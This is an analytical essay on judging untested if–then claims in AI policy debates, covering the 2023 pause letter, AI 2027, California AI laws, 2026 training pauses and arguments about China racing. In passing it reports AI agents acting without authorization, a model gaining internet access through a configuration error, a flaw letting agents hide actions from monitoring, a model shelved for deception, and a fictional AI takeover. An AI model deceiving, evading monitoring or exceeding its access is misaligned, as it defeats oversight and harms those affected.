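A second experiment relied on everyday knowledge. The researchers told 46 students that a school had held a game on a sunny day, then asked whether two claims were true, false or neither. Thirty-two students called "If there is heavy rain on the day, the game is canceled" true, and only two called it false. When the claim mentioned drizzle instead, 27 called it false and four called it true. In another question, about a bat, 42 students rejected the claim that if the animal was a rat, it could fly. All three conditions were false, and a minority answered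 "neither" to each claim.

Milne (2012), in *Indicative conditionals, conditional probabilities, and the "defective truth-table"*, cautions that such judgments don't show which longer arguments people would accept. A survey also can't establish which reading is correct. But these students were reasoning sensibly about the game. Most of them rejected the claim about drizzle because they knew that schools don't usually cancel games for drizzle. The sunshine wasn't the reason, since it was sunny in the heavy rain example too.

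*Betting on conditionals* (Politzer, Over and Baratgin, 2010) makes the same distinction about the claim that if unemployment rises, crime will rise. If unemployment doesn't rise, events have not shown the claim to be true or false, but it may still have been justified if a rise in crime was likely given a rise in unemployment. By the same reasoning, it may have been unjustified. If America never halts, that alone is no reason to reject the halt version of the China claim. Good evidence that Chinese companies were two years behind, or could make little progress without American models to learn from, would be a reason to reject it, whether or not America ever halted.

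## Finding out whether the condition was met

Using a truth table to evaluate an if–then claim requires knowing whether the condition is true, which is often the hard part in policy disputes. In September 2026, OpenAI stopped training its most capable models for 11 days, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026). Someone who had warned that China would win if America slowed down could say that this met the condition, or that 11 days at one company did not count as America slowing down. The right answer depends on how that person had worded the warning.

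There are four possible findings. The halt version of the China claim, in which every American company stops training better models for six months from January 1, 2027, illustrates what we can conclude from each.

- Met: every company stops for the full six months, while Chinese companies carry on. Whoever leads at the end of 2028 then counts for or against the claim.
- Partly met: most of the companies stop, or all of them stop for only two months. The halt version remains untested, but we can test a weaker claim, with a condition that describes what the companies really did.
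- Not yet met: this is the position in December 2026. People can argue about how likely a Chinese lead would be after a halt, but nobody can score the claim, and its author should leave the wording alone.
- Expired: an American company goes on training a better model in January 2027. The forecast is void, and its author can defend it only as a counterfactual, using indirect evidence.

A condition with a deadline can expire long before the outcome is due. The halt version's condition could expire unmet on New Year's Day 2027, two years before anyone was going to check who leads. A condition without a deadline may never expire. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the title of a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, contains a condition that nobody has met yet and gives no date for meeting it. The condition in the agreement version of the China claim is also still unmet. OpenAI promises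 in a policy statement to advocate international ways of deciding when development should slow or stop, but no agreement on this exists yet.

### The threshold, the date and who can check

To choose between the findings, we need a threshold (how much slowing counts), a date by which it must happen, and somebody able to check. The halt version supplies the threshold and the date, but checking would be harder because companies train models inside their own data centers. OpenAI resumed training on October 1 but did not announce this until October 23, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Anyone relying on the company's public statements in mid-October would have thought the pause was still on.

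The size of a training run is hard to judge from outside. The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) estimates that no leading company had yet done a substantially larger run than the one behind GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025, but calls this estimate extremely uncertain because companies reveal so little. Conditions about releases are much easier to judge, because customers notice when a model appears or disappears.

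Inspectors with access to a company can see more, but not everything. In a pilot review in 2026, the evaluators METR and Redwood Research found a flaw that OpenAI's agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the evaluators it had fixed every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but BNN Bloomberg reports that the evaluators had not verified the fixes.

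The threshold must be the one the author stated beforehand, because people who choose it afterwards can get almost any result they like. Suppose five companies pause for 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 weeks, and the ones that pause for 4 and 16 weeks lose their lead. If only a 16-week pause counts as a slowdown, 100% of the companies that slowed down lost their lead, but if any pause counts, only 40% did. Both figures are correct, but an analyst who chooses between them after seeing the results hasn't tested the claim.

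The temptation is just as great with a single case. If a company pauses for two weeks and keeps its lead, supporters of a slowdown will want to count the pause as a slowdown, and opponents will want to dismiss it as trivial. If the company loses its lead, each side will want to say the opposite about the pause.

Many authors never state a threshold. A fair judge can then write down, before looking at the outcome, how listeners at the time would have understood the condition. If two readings were equally natural, the judge should give a verdict on each.

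### The pause that nobody took in 2023

The Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) set an unusually clear threshold. It called for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, which had to begin immediately, be public and verifiable, and include "all key actors". If the labs could not arrange this quickly, the letter said, governments should impose a moratorium. More than 31,000 people signed, including Yoshua Bengio, whose signature was announced in Mila's *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter* (2023). The letter didn't list the key actors or explain how to measure a system's power, but those gaps hardly affect the finding that the condition was not met.

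OpenAI did something similar for a while. In April 2023, Sam Altman told an audience at MIT that the company was not training GPT-5 and would not for some time. But no outsider could verify this, and in May Google announced that it was training a new model, Gemini. That December, Google presented the finished model and reported better scores than GPT-4's on most benchmarks. The condition was therefore not met, and it no longer can be, because companies have been selling systems more powerful than GPT-4 for years. A pause today would need a different threshold, so it would be the condition of a different claim.

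Because the labs kept going, we can check claims about what would happen without a pause against what did happen, but we can't directly check claims about what would happen with one. Similarly, when a patient takes a drug and recovers, doctors can't see how the patient would have done without it.

This doesn't favor either camp, because each made claims of both kinds. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, told the *Australian Financial Review* in April 2023 that he opposed a six-month pause because it would "simply benefit China". His objection also relies on a second claim, that America would keep its lead if nobody paused, since otherwise there would be no lead to protect. The letter's argument can be put in the same form.

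| Claim | Source of the claim | Its condition |
|---|---|---|
| If the labs do not pause, they will go on building systems that nobody can reliably control | the letter | came about |
| If the labs pause for six months, they can agree on shared safety protocols with outside experts | the letter | expired |
| If the labs do not pause, America will keep its lead | implied by Schmidt | came about |
| If the labs pause for six months, China will benefit | Schmidt | expired |

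The first claim has held up fairly well. BNN Bloomberg reports that by October 2026, OpenAI had informed more than 100 organizations about unauthorized activity by its agents. This is strong evidence that a leading developer could not reliably control its systems, but weaker evidence of foresight, because the letter gave no date and already described the AI of 2023 in these terms. It also doesn't show that a pause would have helped. The six months would have ended in the fall of 2023, nearly three years before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face.

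The letter's most alarming passages are questions. It asks whether we should "automate away all the jobs" and whether we should risk losing control of our civilization. Neither had happened by December 2026, but the letter set no deadline, so critics can't fairly count these as failed predictions. For the same reason, the letter doesn't deserve much credit for accuracy either.

Because the pause never happened, we can only observe what the labs agreed on without one. After three years, the industry still had no consensus on how to describe the severity of a jailbreak, a technique for getting around a model's safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The lack of a common standard on this fairly basic matter supports the signers' complaint that the industry was not planning properly, but it doesn't show whether the labs would have agreed on anything if they had stopped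 for six months to try.

American companies still had the strongest models at the end of 2026, which supports the claim that Schmidt's objection relies on. His explicit claim remains untested, as does Prasad and Welch's warning that China might move against Taiwan if it briefly caught up. A six-month pause might or might not have erased the American lead. We can't tell from what happened without a pause, unless we also have evidence about how large the lead was in 2023 and what China could have done in those six months.

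### What AI 2027 predicted and what it left to a choice

*AI 2027*, a scenario that Lifland, Alexander and three co-authors published in April 2025, combines dated forecasts with claims about where a choice would lead. Most of it describes how capable AI would become at each stage up to 2027. That fall, researchers at OpenBrain, a fictional leading company, find signs that their newest AI is deceiving them, and the story splits into two endings. In the "race" ending, the company keeps using the AI, which eventually takes over and kills nearly everyone. In the "slowdown" ending, the company restricts it and builds safer systems, and people stay in control.

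The forecasts for 2025 in AI 2027 were the first that could be checked. In early 2026 the AI Futures Project graded them and found that progress on the quantitative measures had run at about 65% of the predicted pace. AI 2027 predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, would rise from 72% to 85% by the middle of 2025, but it reached only 74.5%. The forecast for OpenAI's yearly revenue was closer, at $18 billion compared with an actual figure of about $20 billion. Most of the qualitative forecasts were on pace, although the graders admit that one was easy because it was already true when they published it.

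The headline figure depends on how the graders combined the results. Averaging all 15 predictions would have given 75%, but they averaged by category so that the seven predictions about computing power would not dominate the total. This made their own forecasts look worse, so it is somewhat less likely that they chose the method to flatter themselves.

The graders also had to decide which forecast to grade. One measure is the length of coding task that AI can complete with 80% reliability. Progress on this measure was 0.66 times the pace predicted in the graph they had originally published. But that graph contained an error, and progress was 1.04 times the pace predicted by a central curve from their underlying model. The graders report both numbers. The fair score for the forecast is 0.66, because it uses the curve that readers saw in 2025, though the 1.04 figure is still useful for judging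 the model behind the graph.

None of this directly tests the endings, because nobody has yet reached the choice they depend on. The slower pace mainly postpones that choice. The scenario put it about 30 months after publication. At 65% of the pace, it would take about 46 months and come in early 2029. The authors expect growth in computing power and staff to slow as well, which would delay it further. The company can't both press on with the suspect AI and restrict it, so events will directly test at most one ending.

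Still, a missed forecast can affect how plausible an ending is if the ending relies on the same facts. Slower progress gives researchers more time to learn how to control AI before the choice arrives, which makes disaster in the "race" ending somewhat less likely. A smaller lead than forecast makes the "slowdown" ending harder to achieve. The scenario placed OpenBrain's competitors three to nine months behind it, but the AI Futures Project now thinks the top American companies are within two months of each other. A company with such a small lead can't slow down for long unless its rivals do too, or the government makes them.

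We also have reason to trust the authors' judgment slightly more or less depending on whether their predictions came true. But skill at predicting revenue and test scores is only loosely related to skill at predicting what a deceptive AI would do with power. So it is a mistake to reject the "race" ending because SWE-bench scores rose slowly, or to accept it because OpenAI's revenue grew quickly.

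### California's vetoed bill and the law that followed

In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill on the safety of the largest AI models. Its opponents predicted what would happen if it became law. The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li wrote in *Fortune* that it would harm AI research in universities and small companies. Jason Kwon of OpenAI warned that it would slow innovation and drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of California. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024, so these predictions were never tested. California's AI industry has prospered since then, but this doesn't show that Li and Kwon were wrong or that the veto saved the industry.

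Exactly a year later Newsom signed SB 53, which took effect on January 1, 2026. Whether it meets the earlier condition depends on which features of SB 1047 worried its opponents. Both bills apply to developers who train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, though SB 1047 also required that the training cost over $100 million. Both require large developers to write down how they will manage catastrophic risks, and both protect whistleblowers.

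SB 1047 went further than SB 53 in the parts its opponents most disliked. It would have barred companies from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as mass casualties. It would also have required companies to have yearly outside audits and be able to shut a model down completely. SB 53 contains none of these duties. Under SB 53, companies must follow the safety frameworks they publish and report serious incidents, or face fines of up to $1 million per violation.

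The finding is still "expired" for the condition as Li and Kwon stated it, that SB 1047 becomes law. But SB 53 partly meets a broader condition, that California regulates the safety of the largest AI models. This allows a test of a weaker claim, that the largest AI companies will leave or stop innovating if the state makes them publish and follow safety frameworks. After 11 months, the evidence is against this claim. OpenAI and Anthropic are both still based in San Francisco, and both have released new models under the law.

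SB 53 isn't a demanding test of even the weaker claim. When OpenAI (2026) published a framework in May to explain how it meets SB 53 and European rules, it noted that its older Preparedness Framework includes practices beyond what current law requires. TensorFeed, an AI news site, describes the new framework as the legally enforceable part of the company's safety policy. If a company already does most of what a law requires, the law is unlikely to drive it away. SB 1047 could have been much more burdensome, especially if a company and the state had disagreed about whether a model was safe to release. SB 53 also provides little evidence about Li's concern for universities and small companies, since its heaviest duties apply only to developers with revenues above $500 million.

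### The interruptions of 2026

Several events in 2026 partly met the condition "if America slows down". On June 9, Anthropic released Fable 5 for general use and gave a few trusted partners Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards. Three days later, the US government barred foreign nationals from using either model after learning of a way around Fable's safeguards. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationalities, so it cut off everyone. The government let some American organizations use Mythos again from June 26, and Fable returned on July 1.

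For those 19 days, one American company could not offer its best models to the public. It could still train new ones, although the ban also covered its own foreign employees and may have slowed their research. The episode could test only the weak claim that a leading American company will lose its place to a rival if it has to withdraw its best models for about three weeks. According to Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, the return of the models restored the situation from before the government stepped in. So the claim was wrong, at least in this case. We learn almost nothing about China from the episode, because a model doesn't become less capable when customers can't use it, and few people would expect a rival several months behind to catch up in 19 days.

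On the day of the ban, Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) objected to recalling a model over a narrow potential jailbreak. If the government applied this standard across the industry, the company argued, new releases would essentially stop, because perfect resistance to jailbreaks did not appear to be possible. OpenAI's release of GPT-6 Astra in September does not refute this claim, because the government had not applied the standard across the industry. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the government had asked OpenAI to limit an earlier model, GPT-5.6, to vetted partners, but this was a request to one other company, not an industry-wide rule about recalls.

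The government also seems to have accepted less than perfect resistance. It lifted the controls after Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases but also stops more harmless requests. Other companies could probably meet such a standard with some delay, so applying it across the industry wouldn't test Anthropic's claim either.

OpenAI's slowdown in August came closer to what people usually mean by slowing AI development, because it affected training. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts, on the latest models the company intended to release. The company was also holding back its largest planned reinforcement learning run while it tested its safeguards. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay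 spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggests this may have been the first public case of a leading lab slowing a model specifically because of its hacking abilities.

The claim here is that if one leading lab pauses part of its training for two weeks, it will fall behind. On September 3 OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra, which it ranked above Anthropic's most advanced models, according to Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026). This is only weak evidence against the claim, because the ranking was OpenAI's own and the company might have released the model earlier or improved it further without the pause. It also gives little support for a longer slowdown, since a lab that keeps up after a two-week pause could still fall behind after a six-month one.

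In September, one of OpenAI's research models used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet, and the company stopped training its most capable models until October 1. With the two weeks in August, OpenAI's training was interrupted for 25 days. The halt version requires about 181 days at all companies, so it would have remained untested even if OpenAI had fallen behind because of the interruptions.

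During the second pause, OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said this was because the model showed high levels of deception and a willingness to go beyond its instructions (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). The decision could test only roughly the racing side's claim that a company that skips a release will lose ground, because OpenAI still offered GPT-6 Astra, which was less than a month old.

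People who want a slowdown often claim that if a company finds its new model unsafe, competition will force it to release the model anyway. OpenAI's decision to scrap Astra 6.1 is a better test of this claim, because the condition was met and OpenAI still did not release the model. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, describes the decision as seemingly unilateral and gives OpenAI credit for it, but objects that a private company should not be the one to decide. This one case refutes the claim that competition always forces a release, though it may still do so most of the time. OpenAI was also under unusual pressure to be careful. It had just disclosed that its agents had accessed government websites without authorization, and AI executives were due to meet President Trump the next day, according to Japan Today's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*.

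OpenAI's decision resembles the choice in *AI 2027*, since a company found signs of deception in its newest model and held it back. But it doesn't meet the condition of the "slowdown" ending, because OpenAI gave up one planned product, while the fictional company has to restrict an AI that already does most of its research.

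## What a false condition does to the argument

When both sides agree that the condition of an if–then claim is false, they can draw the wrong conclusion from that, usually by confusing the claim with the argument it belongs to. An argument uses statements called premises to support a conclusion. An if–then claim is normally one premise among several, so an argument can fail because of a different premise even if the if–then claim is true.

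A common argument for racing goes like this. If China is racing to superintelligence (AI far better than people at nearly all mental work), America must race too. China is racing to superintelligence. So America must race. Logicians call an argument valid if its conclusion has to be true whenever all its premises are true. This argument is valid, but its conclusion could still be false if one of its premises is false.

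The textbook chapter *If–Then Arguments* sets out two valid forms of argument and two invalid ones that people easily mistake for them.

| Form | Example | Valid? |
|---|---|---|
| Affirming the antecedent (modus ponens) | If China is racing, America must race. China is racing. So America must race. | yes |
| Denying the consequent (modus tollens) | If China were racing, it would buy every advanced chip it could. It doesn't. So it isn't racing. | yes |
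| Denying the antecedent | If America pauses, it will lose. America won't pause. So it won't lose. | no |
| Affirming the consequent | If China is racing, its companies will talk about superhuman AI. They do. So China is racing. | no |

Modus tollens also appears in an argument that the journalist Derek Thompson often hears. As he describes it in *How China Thinks About AI* (2026), America must slow down before it builds a machine that escapes human control, but "we can't slow down unless China slows down", and China won't, so America can't. The quoted premise means that if America can slow down, China will too. Since China won't, the conclusion follows. Thompson complains that people in the industry rely on this argument right after telling him they are not experts on China.

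Both premises are doubtful. Amodei rejects the "unless", because he thinks America can slow down as long as China does not catch up. "China won't slow down" might be true only while America keeps going. Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute for International Economics told Thompson that Chinese labs see themselves as fast followers of the American ones. If so, an American slowdown might slow them as well. Beijing might also join a slowdown that it would never start alone. The argument therefore needs the stronger premise that China wouldn't slow down even if America did or offered to, which is another untested if–then claim.

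### Is China racing to superintelligence?

The evidence that China is racing comes mostly from its companies. According to Thompson, a leaked transcript of an investor meeting in May 2026 shows that Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, is devoted to building artificial general intelligence (AGI). Chorzempa adds that Moonshot, another leading lab, also says its goal is AGI, though he calls himself an outlier for taking these ambitions so seriously.

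Chinese developers also talk openly about AI that improves itself. *China races against US for AI’s holy grail* (Chow, 2026) reports that Luo Fuli, who leads the development of Xiaomi's AI model, told policymakers and investors in March that there was already an "actionable path" to it. Tang Jie, a co-founder of Z.ai, considers self-improvement a critical route to AGI but warns that it would make human oversight harder, according to *China's self-improving AI advances towards AGI* (Li, 2026).

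China's Five-Year Plan for 2026–30 promises to "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence". Trivium China's *What China's 15th Five-Year Plan says about AGI, chips, and self-reliance* calls this the first explicit reference to AGI in a major national policy document, but takes "explore" as a sign that Beijing isn't yet convinced that building ever larger models is the only way to reach AGI. *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan* concludes from the brief wording that the government still cares more about near-term uses. The phrase may not even mean AGI. One participant in the LessWrong discussion *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5-year plan* argues that the Chinese is better translated as "general-purpose artificial intelligence" and has appeared in the country's AI plans since 2017.

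Several analysts think China is competing for something other than AGI. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* describes contests over efficiency, adoption, and putting AI into cars, phones and robots, and treats the AGI ambitions of DeepSeek and Alibaba as exceptions. Osaji (2026) argues in *China Is Running a Different AI Race* that Beijing wants the world to use its AI and therefore favors models that are cheap and free to download. The Wire China's *China isn't racing to artificial general intelligence* (2025) goes further and calls the idea of a race to AGI misleading. That position was easier to defend in 2025, before Liang's remarks leaked and many Chinese developers began to discuss self-improvement.

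Companies that are racing to AGI will talk about it, but so will companies that want to impress investors. Concluding from the talk alone that a company is racing is affirming the consequent. Duarte d'Almeida and MacDonald (2016), in *Denying the Antecedent*, discuss an example from the philosopher Luciano Floridi that shows how wrong such a conclusion can be. Suppose that 2% of your emails carry a virus, and that your antivirus software blocks 95% of the infected emails and 5% of the clean ones. The software will almost certainly block an infected email, but only 28% of the emails it blocks are infected, because so many more emails are clean.

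Brookings reports that after Washington relaxed its controls on Nvidia's H200 chips, Beijing limited imports of them to protect its own chip industry. This is the best evidence against a race, but it is good evidence only against a sprint and much weaker evidence against a long race. Concluding by modus tollens that China isn't racing requires the premise that a country in a race would take all the chips it could get. A country that expects the race to last 15 years might accept fewer chips now so that it can make its own later.

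I think a single answer for "China" would be misleading, because the companies and the government seem to want different things.

There is good evidence that some leading Chinese companies are trying to build AGI, but not that the Chinese state is racing to superintelligence. Even the companies may be aiming only for AGI. In *Trump on superintelligence*, jacquesthibs (2026) has the impression that they have begun to take AGI seriously but not superintelligence. jacquesthibs also notes that in November the Communist Party's theory journal warned that an "intelligence explosion" could threaten human survival, though it did not call for a slowdown.

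A supporter of racing could switch to the better-supported premise that some Chinese companies are trying to build AGI. The if–then claim would then have to become "If some Chinese companies are trying to build AGI, America must race to superintelligence." This is much harder to defend, especially if those companies have far less computing power and mostly follow American work. The supporter can't fairly prove the premise about companies and then argue as if they had proved the one about the Chinese state.

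### If China is not racing

If better evidence showed that China was not racing to superintelligence, the argument for racing would no longer support its conclusion. The if–then claim would be unaffected, because it only concerns what America must do if China races. It would also still matter in practice, because people who accept it and want a slowdown should be willing to end the slowdown if Beijing changes course, much as Lifland wants development to resume if talks with China fail.

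The conclusion that America must race could still be true for some other reason. Faster progress might cure diseases or make the country richer. Sacks, who wants the world to run on American technology, could worry about China even if it only wanted to export cheap models. But that worry leads to a different argument, which begins "If China is competing for customers, America must too." Cheaper American models might be a better response to that competition than superintelligence.

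In 2004 the philosophers David Godden and Douglas Walton argued that denying the antecedent has a legitimate use in debate. By denying the condition, a critic shows that the other side has not yet justified its conclusion, and the burden of proof returns to that side. Duarte d'Almeida and MacDonald object that this is simply questioning a premise, which nobody ever thought was a fallacy. They are right about the label, but Godden and Walton's description of the result is still useful. A critic who shows that China isn't racing has answered one argument for racing. To show that America should slow down, the critic needs a separate argument, such as one about losing control of AI.

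### "We did not pause, so we will not lose"

Supporters of racing can make the reverse mistake. The argument "If we pause, we lose; we did not pause; so we will not lose" denies the antecedent, which is invalid because there may be other ways to lose. America could keep going at full speed and still lose if China stole its models, bought enough of its chips or found a better way to train AI.

Philosophers disagree about whether real people often reason like this. In 1994 Michael Burke argued that published writers rarely do, if ever. He searched 81 books and many articles on fallacies and found only nine real passages that anyone had accused of the mistake. He thought a fair reader could interpret all nine as valid. In his main example, an invented one, someone says that capital punishment would be justified if it deterred murder, but it doesn't deter murder, so it isn't justified. Burke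 suggested that the "if" sentence explains the speaker's position, that only deterrence could justify capital punishment. The real argument then has an unstated premise, that capital punishment is not justified if it does not deter murder, and the conclusion follows.

Duarte d'Almeida and MacDonald accept this interpretation of the textbook examples but doubt that the examples are typical. Textbook authors choose passages whose wording closely follows the invalid form, where a writer would be most likely to notice the mistake. In ordinary prose, the if–then claim may be several paragraphs away from the rest of the argument, or may not contain the word "if".

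Bertrand Russell attacked the idea that people who do not believe in God will not behave well by pointing out that Henry VIII was a believer who behaved terribly. But that idea concerns unbelievers, so a wicked believer is no evidence against it. Russell's other example, John Stuart Mill, was relevant because Mill was an admirable unbeliever. The Henry VIII example would count against the claim that belief guarantees good behavior, but hardly anyone has thought that. In 2014 the journalist Nick Cohen made a similar mistake when he answered the claim that there is no morality without religion by pointing to the injustices of Victorian Britain, a religious country.

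These examples show that good writers make the mistake in print, though two cases can't show how often. In the AI dispute, a critic would make the same mistake by answering "If America slows down, it will lose its lead" with the example of a country that never slowed down and lost its lead anyway. The critic needs an example of a country that slowed down and kept its lead.

Burke's advice to look for a valid interpretation first is still good, because people often say "if" when they mean "if and only if". In an example from *If–Then Arguments*, a politician says "Vote for my bill and I'll vote for yours", and everyone understands that the politician won't vote for the other bill otherwise. Similarly, somebody who says "We would gladly slow down if it weren't for China" has presented China as the only obstacle. If China turns out not to be an obstacle, it is fair to hold that person to a slowdown.

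Warnings are less clear. When someone objects to a pause by saying "If we pause, we lose", a listener can fairly assume the speaker thinks a pause would make losing more likely, since the objection would otherwise be pointless. But the listener can't assume the speaker is promising victory without a pause. If the context doesn't settle which the speaker meant, the simplest solution is to ask the speaker what would happen if the condition were false.

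Mark Stone argued in 2012 that denying the antecedent can at least make its conclusion probable. Whether it does depends on how likely the outcome is when the condition is false, which the if–then claim leaves out. Suppose that China has a 70% chance of leading if America halts. If its chance without a halt is 20%, then learning that there will be no halt makes a Chinese lead unlikely. If its chance without a halt is 60%, China will probably lead anyway. In that case, if a halt had only a 5% chance, ruling it out lowers the overall chance of a Chinese lead from 60.5% to 60%. Duarte d’Almeida and MacDonald reply to such proposals that an argument that needs an extra premise to work is no longer an example of denying the antecedent. Here the extra premise is the chance of a Chinese lead without a halt, which alone determines how likely that lead is once a halt is ruled out.

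### Three ways to reject an if–then claim

Someone who rejects "If America halts, China will lead" could mean that America halted and China did not lead. No one can raise this objection to a one-off claim whose condition has not happened, but a counterexample of this kind can refute a general rule. *If–Then Arguments* gives the example of a newspaper that printed the claim that no one is poor by choice opposite a story about nuns who had taken a vow of poverty. Similarly, a single country that held back and kept its lead would refute the rule that a rival always overtakes a leader who holds back.

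The critic could instead mean that if America halts, China will *not* lead. This is also a forecast, and it needs evidence as much as the claim it opposes does.

The critic could instead mean only that China *might* not lead if America halts. Under the halt version of the claim, the chance of a Chinese lead is at least 70%. A critic who thinks the chance is 50% rejects both that claim and the opposite one, that there is at least a 70% chance China won't lead.

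What a critic must show depends on what the critic wants to conclude. If an argument against a halt relies on the 70% figure, a critic can answer it by showing that the figure is too high, and doesn't have to prove that China would not lead. But a critic who recommends a halt because it would be safe has to show that a Chinese lead is unlikely, which takes much more than showing that China might not lead.

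The usual way to show that the outcome might not follow is to find a weak background assumption, which *If–Then Arguments* calls a secondary assumption. In its example, a mechanic tells you that if you push the ignition button, the car will start. You can doubt this if you know that somebody left the headlights on all day. If you push the button and nothing happens, you can reject the claim without knowing what went wrong. Astronomers were in that position when Uranus did not follow the orbit Newton's theory predicted. They had good reason to trust both the theory and their observations, so they could conclude that some unknown assumption was false. The false assumption turned out to be that there was no planet beyond Uranus, and in 1846 they found Neptune.

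The critic of an untested claim can't argue like this, because the condition has never happened. "Something would go wrong with China's plans" is an objection only if the critic can say what. Arbel and Tokson's point that Chinese companies learn from American models is a better objection to the halt version. When the assumptions are too unclear to judge, we should conclude that we can't tell. When the philosopher Rudolf Carnap's young daughter asked him whether he would have his right arm amputated for a million dollars, he said he didn't know and asked whether he would get an anesthetic.

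The claim "If China is racing to superintelligence, America must race" is unusual because its "then" part states a duty. We can't learn whether America should have raced by observing whether it did, so the argument has to be about the claim's assumptions, such as that racing would keep America ahead and that Americans could control a superintelligence they had built. People who think nobody could control one will reject the claim even if China is racing as fast as it can, so evidence about Chinese intentions hardly matters to them. Much of the dispute over whether China is racing therefore can't settle their disagreement with people who accept the claim.

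### Opposed claims that are both untested

Two if–then claims can be equally untested without being equally credible. This matters when an author defends a claim by replying that the critic's claim is also untested. In the testing version of the China claim, American law requires safety tests that raise the cost of training by at most 2%. One person may say that if this becomes law, a Chinese company will have the best model at the end of 2028, while another says that if it becomes law, no Chinese company will. Neither claim has been refuted, since there is no such law yet.

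The second claim is much more credible. At a meeting in Beijing in January 2026, Justin Lin, the technical lead for Alibaba's Qwen models, put the chance of a Chinese company overtaking the American leaders within three to five years at "below 20 percent," according to Liu in *China's AI industry looks unstoppable in the race to best US rivals*. Lin called even that very optimistic. Alexander roughly estimated that a 2% rise in costs would shorten America's lead by less than a week. If both are about right, the chance of a Chinese lead after such a law is roughly 20% at most, and the chance that the opposite claim is true is at least 80%.

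Lin's answer shows why "neither of us has been refuted" is a poor defense of the first claim, even though it is one person's opinion from almost a year ago and he wasn't asked about a testing law.

### Why a chain of likely links can fail

Policy arguments often chain if–then claims, as in "If we regulate AI, we will slow down, and if we slow down, China will overtake us, so if we regulate AI, China will overtake us." *If–Then Arguments* treats this form as valid, however many links it has. That is right if every link holds without exception, but when links are only likely, as most are in policy arguments, the conclusion can be completely wrong.

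In 100 hypothetical cases, a country leads in some technology. It regulates the technology in 10 of them and runs short of chips in the other 90.

| What happened | Cases | The leader slowed down | A rival overtook it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulation | 10 | 9 | 0 |
| Chip shortage | 90 | 90 | 80 |
| Total | 100 | 99 | 80 |

Regulation led to a slowdown in nine cases out of 10, or 90%. Of the 99 slowdowns, 80 ended with a rival in front, or 81%. Each step in the argument is therefore likely, but no country that regulated was ever overtaken. Chip shortages caused all 80 of the slowdowns that ended with a rival in front, so the 81% is not evidence about slowdowns caused by regulation. Perhaps governments relaxed their rules whenever a rival came close, while countries short of chips had no such choice.

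To avoid the mistake, the second link has to include the condition of the first. The question is how often a rival overtakes a country that regulates *and* slows down, which happened in none of the nine cases. The full calculation also counts the cases in which regulation does not cause a slowdown:

P(overtaken, given regulation) = P(slowdown, given regulation) × P(overtaken, given regulation and slowdown) + P(no slowdown, given regulation) × P(overtaken, given regulation and no slowdown)

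In the example this is 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 0, which is zero.

American export controls have left Chinese companies short of advanced chips, and Brookings expects them to keep trailing in computing power for the foreseeable future. This is some evidence that a country that can't get chips falls behind. It isn't evidence that a country falls behind when it makes companies test their models, because those companies would still have their chips.

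Even if a slowdown has the same effect whatever causes it, each extra link makes the conclusion less certain. If regulation has a 90% chance of causing a slowdown, and that slowdown has an 81% chance of leading to being overtaken, the chance that regulation leads to being overtaken this way is 73%. A chain of four links, each 90% likely given all the earlier ones, has a 66% chance of holding.

Longer chains are common in arguments about superintelligence. ChinaTalk's *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement* describes a belief in San Francisco and Washington that whoever first gets AI to improve itself will win, but adds that China is not currently close to doing so. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has extended the chain. As Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace summarized Bessent's view for Thompson, a China with superintelligence could destroy America's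 cyber and nuclear capabilities and keep the country permanently subservient.

Sheehan doubts the last link and says that specialists in nuclear security find it hard to accept. The link may also depend on how China got ahead. Even if a superintelligence could disarm a country ten years behind, it wouldn't necessarily be likely to disarm one that safety testing had put a few weeks behind. Anyone who uses this chain against a testing law needs evidence about the second case.

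## Weighing the evidence for an untested claim

Indirect evidence can show that an untested claim was probably right or probably wrong, even though nobody can check the claim by looking at its outcome. This evidence is mostly about how the condition would have led to the outcome, what the other side intended, what happened in similar cases where the condition was met, and why it wasn't met this time.

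Detailed knowledge of the mechanism can be enough to support an untested claim. After the arrest of Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer who had spied for Moscow, the agency asked which security procedures would have exposed him sooner. Nobody had tried those procedures on him, but the investigators knew enough about his habits and his handlers' methods to answer with some precision, according to Lebow (2000) in *What's So Different about a Counterfactual?*.

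Records of the other side's intentions can overturn a widely believed claim. President Kennedy thought that Nikita Khrushchev would not have sent missiles to Cuba in 1962 if America had stood firmer in earlier crises. Evidence that emerged in the 1980s suggested instead that Khrushchev sent the missiles secretly because he overestimated Kennedy's resolve and feared that the US Navy would stop an open shipment. But even after searching archives in four countries, Lebow and a colleague had no hard evidence of the motives behind some key decisions, partly because Khrushchev told different officials what each wanted to hear.

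Similar cases help most when there are many of them. To estimate how many British men of each age the First World War killed, the historian Jay Winter used a life insurance company's prewar death rates to project how many would have died without the war. Disputes over AI lack comparable evidence, since no one has records of thousands of slowdowns.

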